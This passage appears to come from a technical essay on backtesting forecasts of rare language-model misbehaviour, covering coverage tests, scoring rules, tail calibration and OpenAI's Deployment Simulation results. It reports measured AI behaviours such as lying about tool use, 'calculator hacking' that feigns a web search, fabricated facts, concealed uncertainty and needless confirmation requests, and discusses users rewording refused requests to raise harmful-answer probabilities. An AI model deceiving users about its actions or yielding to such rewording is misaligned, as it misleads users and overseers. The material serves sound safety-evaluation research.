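LR = 2 log[((1 − x/N)/(1 − p))^(N − x) · ((x/N)/p)^x].

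LR is twice the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, the probability of the results under the observed miss rate divided by their probability under the stated rate. It is zero when the two rates agree and grows as they move apart. If the trials are independent and N is large, a tester who rejects the method when LR exceeds 3.84 will do so in about 5% of backtests when the stated rate is right.

For the four misses at 90%, LR is 1.78 and the p-value (the probability that a correct method would give a result at least this extreme) is 18%. The same test applied only to outcomes above the interval, with p = 0.05, gives an LR of 5.59 and a p-value of 1.8%, which is a rejection.

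The large-sample rule works badly with 20 trials. At five misses, LR is 3.69, just short of rejection. At zero misses, the formula contains the logarithm of zero, and Campbell (2005), in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, calls the test undefined there. MathWorks' *pof* function uses the limiting value, −2N log(1 − p), which is 4.21 for these trials. With that value, the test rejects a method with zero misses, although a correct 90% method has no misses in 12% of such backtests. In total, the test rejects a correct method 13% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Computing the binomial probabilities directly is better with so few trials.

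MathWorks labels the result "accept" or "reject", but its documentation notes that "accept" only means the test failed to reject the model. In one of its examples, losses on an equity index exceed a 99% limit on 17 of 1,043 days, when about 10 would be expected. The p-value is 6%, so at the usual 5% level the test does not reject a limit that was exceeded 63% more often than stated.

### When the trials are not independent

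Calculating LR involves multiplying the probabilities of the trials, which is valid only if the trials are independent. Suppose the 20 trials came from four pools of queries, and the five trials on each pool always hit or missed together. A correct 90% method would then have a 34% chance of five or more misses, because missing on one pool would be enough. If the trials were independent, the chance would be 4%.

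Dependence can also hide a bad method. If true coverage is 80%, there is a 41% chance that all four pools hit, in which case the tester sees 20 hits out of 20. With 20 independent trials, the chance of that result would be about 1%.

Real dependence is usually weaker. If each pool supplies k trials whose results have a correlation of ρ, the N trials carry about as much information on coverage as N/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. The tester can also compute error bars by resampling whole pools instead of single trials, though with the 19 pools of Jones and colleagues those error bars would be rough.

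Campbell treats the independence of misses, days when losses exceed the limit, as a requirement separate from coverage. A bank with misses on 1% of days, but always on two days running, has the right coverage but a bad forecast, because it should have raised the next day's limit after the first miss. Christoffersen's test checks for this by comparing the miss rate on days after a miss with the rate on other days. Trials on query pools have no natural order in time, so the equivalent check is whether misses cluster in particular pools, models or behaviours.

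### How many trials a verdict needs

Even with independent trials, a small backtest often fails to detect a faulty method. Suppose the tester rejects a method's 90% intervals after five or more misses in 20 trials. This rule rejects a correct method 4% of the time. If the true coverage is 80%, the intervals miss twice as often as stated, but the rule rejects the method only 37% of the time. The probability of detecting a fault of a given size is the test's power.

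Researchers often aim for 80% power, which takes about 70 trials by a normal approximation. The exact binomial power with 70 trials and rejection at 12 misses is 77%, and it first passes 80% at 78 trials, with rejection at 13 misses. Smaller faults take far more trials to detect. A true coverage of 85% instead of 90% takes about 250, and a 95% upper bound that fails 10% of the time takes about 150.

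Banks have the same difficulty with a year of trading days. According to Campbell, Kupiec found that one year of data would catch a bank reporting a limit that fails on 3% of days instead of 1% only 65% of the time, and that two years would raise this to about 90%. (Campbell gives the rejection threshold as eight misses in 255 days, but the 65% matches a threshold of seven. With eight, the power would be 50%.)

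Failing to reject a claimed coverage level is also much weaker evidence than positive support for it. To claim with 95% confidence that coverage is at least some level, the tester needs a result that a method at or below that level would produce at most 5% of the time. If there are no misses, the tester needs enough trials, N, that the claimed coverage raised to the power N is at most 0.05.

| Coverage to support with 95% confidence | Trials needed without a miss |
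|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |

A single miss raises the last figure from 299 to 473. A method with exactly 99% true coverage would complete 299 trials without a miss only 5% of the time, and even one with 99.9% coverage would miss at least once about a quarter of the time. With 1,000 evaluation queries and 10,000 held-out queries per trial, 299 separate trials use about 3.3 million queries.

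### Average coverage and coverage within groups

Pooling trials from different settings gives the tester more of them, but the total can hide failures. Suppose a tester runs 120 independent trials of a 90% interval at three extrapolation factors:

| Extrapolation factor | Trials | Hits | Empirical coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 40 | 100% |
| 100 | 40 | 36 | 90% |
| 900 | 40 | 32 | 80% |
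| All | 120 | 108 | 90% |

The overall figure is exactly right because overcoverage at a factor of 10 offsets undercoverage at 900. A developer who needs a long extrapolation would be relying on the group with the worst coverage. The overall figure also depends on how the tester divided the trials. If the groups had 20, 20 and 80 trials and the same coverage in each, it would be 85%.

Reporting results separately for each behaviour, model and factor avoids this, but leaves fewer trials in each group. A correct method has eight or more misses in 40 trials about 4% of the time. Across three groups, the chance that at least one reaches that number is about 12%, so a single bad group could be due to chance. A steady fall in coverage as the factor grows is more convincing evidence of a real problem, especially if the tester predicted it.

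Any grouping or selection of trials must depend only on facts known before the outcome. If someone keeps only the trials in which the worst query fell in the top tenth of its forecast distribution, half of the outcomes will lie above the 90% interval even for a perfect method.

Two groups of forecasts can have opposite biases that cancel when pooled, with no visible difference in total coverage between the groups. In *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024) discuss a forecaster who knows the true normal distribution of each outcome but issues an equal mixture of that distribution and a copy shifted up or down by one standard deviation, choosing the direction at random. Every central interval still has the right coverage, whichever way the shift goes. But the outcome exceeds the 95% upper bound about 1% of the time when the shift is upward and about 9%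 when it is downward. This bias is visible only if one sorts the trials by direction and counts the misses above the bound.

Allen and colleagues call a forecast auto-calibrated if, on the occasions when it gives a particular distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. Such a forecast can still leave out available information. For example, a forecast that gives the long-run distribution of rainfall every day is auto-calibrated, but it predicts too much rain in dry weather and too little in wet weather. The equivalent here would be a forecast that gives the same interval for every behaviour and has the right coverage on average. To check for this problem, Allen and colleagues suggest grouping the trials by the information left out and drawing a separate plot for each group.

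### Charging for width

Coverage is easy to game. A forecaster can get exactly 90% coverage by stating a range from 0 to 1 in nine trials out of ten and an impossible range in the tenth, even though this gives no information about the model.

The interval score prevents this by adding the interval's width to a penalty for misses. For an interval from l to u with nominal coverage 1 − α and an outcome y, the score is

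- u − l if y lies inside the interval,
- u − l + (2/α)(l − y) if y is below it,
- u − l + (2/α)(y − u) if y is above it.

A lower score is better here. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most recent work uses this convention, although an influential earlier paper used the opposite one. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so each unit by which the outcome misses the interval adds as much to the score as 20 units of width.

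The factor 2/α gives the forecaster a reason to state honest limits. Raising the upper end by a small amount δ always adds δ to the score, and it subtracts (2/α)δ whenever the outcome is above the interval. The expected increase and decrease are equal when the outcome is above the interval with probability α/2, which is 5% for a 90% interval. The same argument applies to the lower end.

At 90%, correct intervals have an average score of 4.1, in units of the standard deviation of the forecast error. Among the faulty intervals in the earlier table, the average is 4.9 for those that are a third too narrow, 6.4 for those that are too low, and 6.6 for those that are too wide. The narrow and low intervals have the same coverage, but the outcomes that miss fall farther outside the low ones. The intervals that are too wide have almost perfect coverage but the worst score.

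The scale matters when the outcomes are elicitation probabilities. Suppose an interval runs from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ and the outcome is 10⁻³. The upper end was too low by a factor of 100, but on the probability scale the penalty is only 20 × 0.00099, or about 0.02. On the score scale ψ, where the Gumbel-tail method fits its line, the penalty for the same miss is about 10. A probability range from 0 to 1 is infinitely wide on that scale. The forecaster has to choose the scale in advance, and has to compare methods on the same trials because some behaviours are harder to forecast than others.

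The interval score also gives the same penalty to misses above and below the interval. For a safety decision, the tester can score the upper bound alone. The penalty for a 95% bound is then 0.05 per unit of error when the bound is above the outcome and 0.95 when it is below, so an underestimate gets 19 times the penalty of an overestimate of the same size.

### What no average score can detect

A forecaster who states intervals at every level has in effect stated a whole probability distribution. A scoring rule for such forecasts is proper if no forecast gets a better expected score than the true distribution. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that no proper scoring rule can show whether a forecast has the right kind of tail.

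They begin with single-number forecasts. A quantity is elicitable if some scoring rule gives the best expected score only when the forecast equals the quantity's true value. The mean is elicitable, through squared error, and so are quantiles, but the tail index and the highest possible value of a distribution are not. When two distributions are mixed, each of these last two quantities takes the more extreme of the two distributions' values, however small a share of the mixture the more extreme distribution makes up.

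The proof assumes that a score can identify the heaviness of a tail, then derives a contradiction by mixing a light-tailed distribution with a growing share of a heavy-tailed one. When the share is zero, the light answer must get the better expected score, and when the share is 100%, the heavy answer must. The difference in expected score changes linearly with the share, so the two answers tie for some mixture in between. But every mixture with any heavy share has the heavy tail, so the heavy answer should score strictly better there. Brehmer and Strokorb also show that, under mild conditions, no finite set of well-behaved elicitable quantities is enough to calculate the index, whereas two are enough for the variance, which isn't elicitable either.

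Even when a forecast states the whole distribution, its expected score can't reliably show whether the tail is right. For any proper scoring rule with finite expected scores, Brehmer and Strokorb mix a small share λ of a heavier-tailed distribution into the true one. The mixture has the wrong tail, but a small enough λ brings its expected score arbitrarily close to the best possible score.

In their construction the forecast has the heavier tail, so it is too cautious. Similar algebra covers the dangerous case, in which the forecast leaves out a rare, riskier kind of query. If that kind makes up a share λ of queries (say, one in 10,000), the omission worsens the expected score per query by at most λ times as much as it would on a test made up only of risky queries.

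The result is less damaging for these backtests than it may seem. Brehmer and Strokorb point out that practitioners often want a high quantile, which is elicitable, and use the tail index only as a step towards it. A backtest of the worst query also scores the maximum of n queries instead of each query separately. If n is 100,000 and a risky kind of query occurs once in 10,000, almost every held-out set contains some, and a forecast that left them out would score badly. The backtest still can't show whether a forecast accounts for kinds of query much rarer than one in n.

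A suitable score may still be too noisy to use. Brehmer and Strokorb warn that the average of a badly behaved score can vary so much that practical sample sizes are too small. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) lists both problems among its limitations.

Allen and colleagues prove that using several scoring rules together doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose that, for every forecast with too heavy a tail, at least one proper rule in a collection scored it worse than the true distribution by a fixed amount. Then the largest penalty in the collection would be infinite whenever the outcome distribution had a heavier tail than the forecast. A forecast with a slightly too light tail would get the same infinite penalty as one with a much too light tail, so the collection could not rank them.

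### Calibration in the tail

Allen and colleagues propose checking the tail directly. Choose a high threshold t, such as a worst-query risk of 0.1. The first comparison is between how many outcomes exceeded t and how many the forecasts implied:

occurrence ratio = (number of outcomes above t) / (sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding t).

A ratio above 1 means that the forecasts gave too little probability to high outcomes. The other comparison concerns severity, meaning how far above t those outcomes were. For an outcome y above t and a forecast with cumulative distribution F, compute

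z = (F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)).

The value z is the outcome's position within the part of the forecast above the threshold t, from 0 at the threshold to 1 at the far end. If the forecasts are right about severity, the values of z are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many values near 1 mean that the outcomes exceeded the threshold by more than forecast.

The formal definition requires that, as t rises towards the highest possible outcome, the occurrence ratio approaches 1 and the z values approach an even spread. Both conditions are needed. A forecast whose probabilities above t are all half the correct size has the right severity but an occurrence ratio of 2. Allen and colleagues also construct a forecaster who gets the average frequency right but is so wrong about when extreme outcomes occur that the severity condition fails completely.

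They prove that neither correct coverage of every central interval nor calibration in the tail implies the other. In one of their examples, outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the forecaster picks at random between two forecasts, one spread evenly from −1 to 1 and the other from 0 to 2. All central intervals have exactly the right coverage. But the two forecasts give probabilities of 5% and 55% to an outcome above 0.9, an average of 30%, when the true probability is 10%. A perfect calibration plot therefore isn't evidence about the tail. Auto-calibration guarantees calibration in the tail, but is hard to establish with plots.

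Allen and colleagues tried the method on 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts for 112 weather stations in central Europe. They compared two statistical corrections of the same weather model, one based on a logistic distribution and the other on the generalised extreme value distribution, the family that includes the Gumbel. Both were much more reliable overall than the uncorrected model. The logistic version gave far too little probability to heavy rain, while the extreme-value version did well there. However, the logistic version was about 1% better on a standard proper score, so a tester who relied on the average score would have chosen the version that was worse at forecasting heavy rain.

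Even the better version didn't pass every test. At the highest threshold, 15 mm of rain, the p-value was 0.83 for the severity test but 0.04 for the occurrence test. These p-values are probably too small, because the tests treated the forecasts as independent even though nearby stations get rain from the same storms.

Fifteen millimetres is roughly the 99.5th percentile, which leaves about 400 cases above the threshold. A backtest on language models will have far fewer, so a tester would need a lower threshold and could say little about severity, but could still use the occurrence ratio. Suppose that in 60 independent trials the forecast probabilities of a worst-query risk above 0.1 add up to 6, and the measured risk exceeds 0.1 in 12 trials. The ratio is 12/6 = 2, and correct forecasts would give 12 or more such trials at most about 1.5% of the time. Forecasts with a ratio of 2 would understate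 the probability of crossing the developer's limit by about half, even if their 90% intervals contained 90% of the outcomes.

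## Forecasts compared with behaviour after release

In the language-model backtests described so far, the evaluation queries and the held-out queries come from the same pool, so the two sets differ only in size. After release, different people use the model, they bring new requests and tools, and they may change their habits once they learn what it can do. A method that passes every test on held-out queries could therefore still fail after release.

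OpenAI published a test under these conditions in June 2026. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast how often a new model would misbehave and compared the forecasts with its behaviour in real use. They call the method Deployment Simulation.

### Old conversations, new replies

The tester draws user messages at random from an earlier model's traffic, after software has removed identifying details, and keeps each conversation up to that message (the prefix). The new model writes the next reply, and another model, the grader, labels the reply for each behaviour on a fixed list. The forecast for each behaviour is the share of replies with that label. After the release, the same grader labels a sample of the new model's real replies.

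Each prefix gets one reply, so the share estimates the average elicitation probability across all prefixes, not a tail quantile or the probability for the worst query.

The list had 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as inventing the results of a tool. In the main test, GPT-5.4 Thinking replied to prefixes from GPT-5.2's traffic. Williams and colleagues also made retrospective forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They used about 1.3 million conversations in total, about 700,000 from GPT-5.4 after its release and about 200,000 from each of three earlier models.

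The traffic came only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attachments and API use, so neither the forecasts nor the outcomes cover them.

### Registering the forecasts

To register a forecast, a forecaster deposits it with a third party, along with the scoring rule and the measurement period, before anyone knows the outcome. This prevents one kind of leakage, in which the forecaster picks settings after seeing the held-out results. Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts on 6 March 2026, improved the simulation after the release, and registered new forecasts on 20 April. They first looked at the outcomes the next day. They later corrected two errors in their baselines.

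The simulation was compared with two baselines. The first assumes that each behaviour will stay as common as it was with the previous model. The second, which covers only nine behaviours, uses OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. It converts the failure rate on these prompts into a forecast using a line fitted to three earlier models.

| Version of the forecasts | Better than the previous model's rate | Better than challenging prompts |
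|---|---|---|
| Registered 6 March | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| Registered 20 April | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Corrected after the outcomes were known | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

The p-values come from average log scores, so they need not follow the counts. The first registered forecasts did not significantly beat either baseline. One later correction fixed a copying error that had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7, which made the first baseline look worse than it was. Because the forecasts were registered, readers can see how much each change affected the result.

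Williams and colleagues write that the first registration preceded the release. But they also write that the measurement period, which began on 12 March, started seven days after the release. That puts the release on 5 March, the same date as OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report for the model. The one-day discrepancy matters little, because the registration still came before the first measured conversation.

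In that system card, OpenAI published forecasts for the 11 kinds of disallowed content as single percentages without intervals. It expected the real rates to be lower than the forecasts, because other safeguards would stop some of the bad replies. Ten of the 11 rates that Williams and colleagues later measured were higher than forecast. Changes in measurement may explain part of this, since GPT-5.2's rate of disallowed sexual content was 60 per 100,000 in the system card and 89 in the paper.

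### How far off the rates were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, reports a median multiplicative error of 1.5 across all the releases. With that error, a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies would be forecast to occur either 15 or 6.7 times. The median error was also 1.5 for the 20 final GPT-5.4 forecasts. Nine of them were off by more than that, and all nine were too low.

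The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000, based on only three or four flagged replies, and the measured rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. Using GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 as the forecast would have given a much smaller error.

Williams and colleagues state no intervals for their forecasts and count no coverage. Their bar charts show one standard error of sampling noise around each rate. The published rates do allow a rough coverage count, using a formula adapted from the noise bands in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). If k simulated replies have the label and the forecaster expects k′ labelled replies in the measured traffic, a 90% interval for the measured rate is about

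forecast × exp(±1.645 √(1/k + 1/k′)).

With about 200,000 simulated replies and 700,000 measured ones, k′ is 3.5 times k. The table applies the formula to ten of the behaviours. All rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | 90% interval | Measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceals uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 316 to 364 | 246.8 | below |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 180 to 218 | 206.8 | inside |
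| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 113 to 143 | 322.3 | above |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 29 to 45 | 63.4 | above |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17 to 30 | 17.6 | inside |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 11 to 22 | 15.9 | inside |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.1 to 9.6 | 3.7 | inside |
| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 1.5 to 6.6 | 5.2 | inside |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 to 4.7 | 35.2 | above |
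| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.4 to 4.1 | 4.6 | above |

The nominal 90% intervals contain the outcome for 10 of the 20 behaviours, an empirical coverage of 50%. Of the 10 outcomes outside their intervals, eight are above and two are below. A few outcomes are so close to an endpoint that a slightly different sample size would move them across it, but the intervals would still contain between about 8 and 11 outcomes.

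The intervals were least reliable for common behaviours. Of the seven behaviours with forecasts above 25 per 100,000, only one had a measured rate inside its interval. Common behaviours produce large counts and therefore narrow intervals, which leave little room for errors other than sampling noise.

A forecaster could instead set the band's width from past errors. In the 18 retrospective forecasts for disallowed content for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the three largest errors were factors of 4.0, 3.8 and 2.3. If the next error were equally likely to take any rank among these 18, it would be at most a factor of 2.3 in 84% of cases and at most a factor of 4.0 in 95%. For GPT-5.4, 16 of the 20 outcomes fall within a factor of 2.3 of their forecasts, and 19 fall within a factor of 4.0.

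That is close to the nominal levels, but nobody stated these bands in advance. All 20 outcomes come from one release, so one fault in the simulation can affect many forecasts. The bands are also wide. For a forecast of 10 per 100,000, the wider one runs from 2.5 to 40 per 100,000.

### Predicting the direction of change

Williams and colleagues get better results when they forecast only whether a behaviour will become more or less common. They replay the same prefixes with the old and new models and compare the simulated rates, so errors that affect both simulations largely cancel.

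Across three releases, there were 13 cases in which a behaviour's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Because there are so few cases, the 95% error bars are wide, running from 64% to almost 100% for the simulation and from 25% to 81% for the challenging prompts. Only four of the 13 cases concern GPT-5.4. The simulation was right in all five cases where the methods differed. In three of those five, the challenging prompts had produced no extremist content from either model, and the tie counted as a wrong prediction.

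The restriction to large changes is more of a problem when Williams and colleagues compare forecast rates. The simulation beat the assumption of no change for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and for 3 of the other 9. But selecting the 11 this way guarantees that assuming no change was wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 for each of them. A comparison over all 20 behaviours is fairer, and it showed no clear advantage for the simulation.

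### When the traffic changes

To measure how much of the error came from changed traffic, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own traffic with GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would reproduce the real rates apart from sampling noise. Any further gap comes from the simulated environment, for example because a web search returns different results or the model runs on different software. Comparing GPT-5.4's replies to prefixes from the old and new traffic then isolates the effect of the change in traffic.

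Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging, but it was a mild test of changed traffic because the GPT-5.2 sample ended on 31 January, the GPT-5.4 sample began on 12 March, and both came from the same product. Williams and colleagues warn against taking the result as evidence that the method would cope with a sudden change in a model's capabilities.

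Rates also changed while a single model was in use. For the typical behaviour, this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next. OpenAI's updates to its system prompts may account for some of it. Williams and colleagues drew prefixes from a long period and now think the most recent traffic might have been a better choice.

Even a modest change in a behaviour's rate can sharply reduce the coverage of an interval that allows only for sampling noise. Suppose a behaviour is 1.5 times as common in the new traffic. With the sample sizes above, the 90% interval around a forecast of 10 per 100,000 would contain the measured rate only about half the time, and the interval around a forecast of 100 per 100,000 would almost never contain it.

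Forecasts of the worst query have the same weakness. If risky queries become three times as common after release, the true Q(100,000) rises to the old Q(300,000), or from 0.017 to 0.034 in the worked example. By the variance formula, a 95% upper bound on the worst query would then fail in about 11% of deployments. With 10,000 evaluation queries and the top 100 scores, the bound is tighter and would fail in about 19%. A backtest on held-out queries from the old traffic would still show a 5% failure rate in both cases.

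The environment is hardest to reproduce for agents, which may make hundreds of tool calls in one task. To address this, OpenAI tested using a second model to imitate the tools on about 120,000 coding tasks from its own employees. When that model had the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time and examples of earlier tool results, a third model picked the simulated version as the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without these aids, it did so 11.6% of the time.

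### What the grader counts

All these rates depend on a grader's labels, and a grader can flag harmless replies or miss bad ones. Using the same grader before and after release doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a behaviour really occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, the simulation produces it only 5 times in 100,000, and the grader wrongly flags another 10 replies in each sample. The forecast is then 15 and the measured rate 20, so the forecast appears too low by a factor of 1.33 when the true factor is 2. Missed cases can make both rates too low while leaving the ratio between them correct.

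The results for fabricated facts, the most common behaviour in GPT-5.4's measured traffic, are doubtful because the grader for this behaviour is known to be less precise, according to the GPT-5.6 card. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) adds that removing identifying details may also cause false labels. The grader also uses the model's written reasoning to detect deception, so it would miss more cases if deception were less visible in future models' reasoning.

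### Who can check the forecasts

OpenAI chose the behaviours, built the grader, supplied the private traffic and scored its own forecasts. Registration limited what it could change afterwards, but outsiders can't repeat the measurement.

So far the method has one completed forecast of this kind. OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and warned of "significant biases" in some estimates. In the GPT-5.6 card in July, it reported that it could not fairly check them because the simulation had changed too much. It did check the new simulation by replaying GPT-5.5's traffic with GPT-5.5. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, and several of the latter errors fell outside the 90% noise band. Because the model and traffic were the same on both sides, this check tests the environment, not a forecast. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System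 Card* (2026) includes another simulation, on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more severe misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Outsiders can use public conversations instead. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, which users agreed to make public in return for free access to older OpenAI models. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. They picked the better-behaved of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. External auditors usually can't see a model's reasoning either, and without it the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5 to 3.1.

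*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five models. Its WildChat forecasts were within about a factor of 11 of the real rate 95% of the time, a range calculated from the errors themselves. For six behaviours connected with tools and longer tasks, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. About two thirds of the conversations in the WildChat sample had no more than two user messages, so the sample contains little of the work people now give to agents.

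### Average rates and worst queries

Deployment Simulation can reveal errors that no split of a single query pool would show, such as those caused by changed traffic, unrealistic tools or differences between the test software and the real product. But it can only measure behaviours common enough to appear in the sample. OpenAI puts the limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues expect a simulation of a million conversations to miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million.

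A tester also can't learn much about the worst query from an average rate. A rate of 10 per 100,000 could mean that every prefix has an elicitation probability of 0.0001, or that one prefix in 10,000 produces the behaviour every time. The tester can't distinguish these two cases with only one reply per prefix.

Williams and colleagues suggest that later versions could oversample conversations likely to go wrong and then correct the estimate for the oversampling. A tester could also combine the two kinds of backtest. They would measure the candidate model's elicitation probabilities on prefixes from old traffic, fit the tail, and state an interval for the highest probability in a larger set of prefixes collected after release. Measuring the model's probabilities on those later prefixes would then test the extrapolation and the effect of the change in traffic together.

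## Whether good coverage justifies relying on a forecast

Suppose a method's 95% upper bounds held in about 95% of backtest trials. The developer applies it to a new model and gets a bound below the limit for release. Relying on that bound takes five premises:

1. The intervals contained their targets at the nominal rate in the backtest.
2. The queries after release resemble those in the pool.
3. Coverage measured at an extrapolation factor of 100 carries over to a factor of a million.
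4. The measured behaviour is the harm that matters.
5. The interval is narrow enough to change the decision.

The backtest gives direct evidence mainly for the first premise. If a developer thinks there is a 90% chance that the premises about queries, scale and harm are all true, their confidence in a 95% bound should be only about 86%, plus the probability that one of those premises is false and the bound still holds.

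### What the backtest can establish

A failure rate that matches the stated rate over a few dozen trials is weak support for relying on a forecast. Three failures in 60 independent trials matches a stated rate of 5%, but a method with a true failure rate of 12% would have three or fewer failures in about one such backtest out of twenty. The trials also come from older models. New safety training might lower the elicitation probabilities of familiar requests but not those of unusual ones, which would give the new model a heavier tail than any model in the backtest.

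The developer can address both problems by planning for a 12% failure rate instead of 5% and repeating the backtest on the new model before release. The pool of queries already exists, so the developer only needs to measure the elicitation probabilities again. More computing time helps much less with the next three premises.

### Users who adapt

Jones and colleagues studied what they call non-adaptive adversaries, whose next query doesn't depend on the model's last answer. But real users reword a request when the model refuses it, and even a plain rewording can make a harmful answer much more likely. In the rewording experiment by Angell and colleagues, rewording one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 0.19.

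Users can also share harmful queries they find. Suppose someone finds the worst query in the worked example and posts it online, and 1,000 people then send it. Its elicitation probability is still 0.017, so the forecast of worst-query risk remains correct. But the expected number of harmful outputs from this query rises from 0.017 to 17, so the forecast of aggregate risk is badly wrong.

If users search for better attacks, the worst-query forecast fails too. Suppose their search makes risky queries 100 times as common. The worst of 100,000 queries is then about as risky as the worst of ten million from the old pool. The tail quantile rises from 0.017 to 0.16, and the worst query's risk exceeds the 95% upper bound of 0.18 in more than half of deployments.

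Jones and colleagues hope that past queries are representative of later ones for many kinds of risk, and they suggest building evaluation sets from earlier usage or a small beta test. OpenAI's comparison with live traffic gives that hope some support, although the two samples were only about six weeks apart. The hope is more reasonable for accidents than for attacks, because people who aren't trying to cause a failure have no reason to change their queries to make one more likely.

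For attacks, a tester could measure whole conversations instead of single queries. An attacking model would reword its request after each refusal. The tester would estimate the probability that a conversation ends in a harmful answer, then forecast the risk for a larger number of conversations. This would account for what one attacker learns from the model, but would miss anything attackers learn from one another.

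### From a factor of 100 to a factor of a million

A hypothetical model is much safer than the one in the worked example, with an elicitation probability of 10⁻¹² at the top-1% mark and 10⁻¹⁰ at the top-0.1% mark. One query in a million is of a different kind, perhaps a request in a language that the safety training left out, and each such query elicits the behaviour half the time. The table gives the upper bounds that a forecaster would calculate from 1,000 ordinary queries and ten fitted scores, assuming a straight tail.

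| Deployment size | Extrapolation factor | 95% upper bound on the worst query | Expected queries of the rare kind | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.00002 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10 million | 10,000 | 0.0017 | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 billion | 1 million | 0.025 | 1,000 | nearly 100% |

A backtest pool of 100,000 queries has a 90.5% chance of containing none of the rare kind. If it contains one, that query affects only one of the nine separate trials that the pool allows at n = 10,000. A correct 95% bound would fail at least once in nine trials 37% of the time, so the tester could easily attribute the failure to chance. The method therefore usually passes. In a deployment of ten million queries, the worst query has an elicitation probability of 0.5, about 300 times the upper bound. With one answer per query, the ten or so queries of this kind produce about five harmful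 outputs.

The original worked example would pass this test only because its 90% prediction interval for ten million queries, which runs from 0.007 to 0.59, happens to include 0.5.

Even a larger pool can miss rare kinds of query. If a pool of 100,000 contains no queries of some kind, their true frequency could still be as high as about 3 in 100,000. At that frequency, a deployment of a billion queries would contain about 30,000 of them.

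Jones and colleagues are more optimistic, writing that forecasting for billions of queries "only requires slightly more extrapolation" on a plot with logarithmic axes. From 1,000 evaluation queries, the line has to extend three times as far to reach a deployment of a billion as to reach one of 100,000, because it spans six factors of ten instead of two. If the tail stays straight, the longer extrapolation widens the interval by an amount the forecaster can calculate. But it also covers every kind of query with a frequency between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and the backtest had little chance of including most of these.

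Another fair reply is that every extrapolation has this limit, as Engelke and colleagues note. A developer who rejects the forecast for this reason and relies on a clean test of 1,000 queries is assuming even more. This is a good argument for preferring the forecast to the clean test, but it gives no reason to believe the 95% figure.

Searching for the rare kinds directly would give the developer better evidence. Testers can optimise prompts to produce the behaviour, or fine-tune the model to bring it out. Jones and colleagues warn that such searches can find cases too rare ever to occur in use, and can miss real ones by exploring the wrong sort of input. Searching and forecasting work better together. If a search finds the rare kind, the developer can learn from a hundred queries of that kind that it elicits the behaviour about half the time, and can estimate roughly how common it is from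 logs of several million past messages. The forecaster can then treat it as a separate group. For kinds that neither the search nor the logs reveal, coverage at a factor of a million remains an assumption.

### One sentence and any harmful answer

The fixed harmful sentence in the main experiments of Jones and colleagues is only one of many ways to give the same instructions, so a harmful answer in any wording is at least as likely as that sentence. A correct upper bound on the sentence's probability is therefore not an upper bound on the probability of a harmful answer. If a model had 1,000 equally likely ways to word the instructions, a bound of 0.0001 on one of them would correspond to a total risk of up to 0.1.

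A forecaster could correct for this if the ratio were the same for every query, but it surely varies. A query that asks for a numbered list makes the fixed sentence very unlikely but may still have a good chance of getting the instructions. Since the Gumbel-tail method fits its line to only the ten highest scores, ranking queries by the probability of the fixed sentence could mean using the wrong ten.

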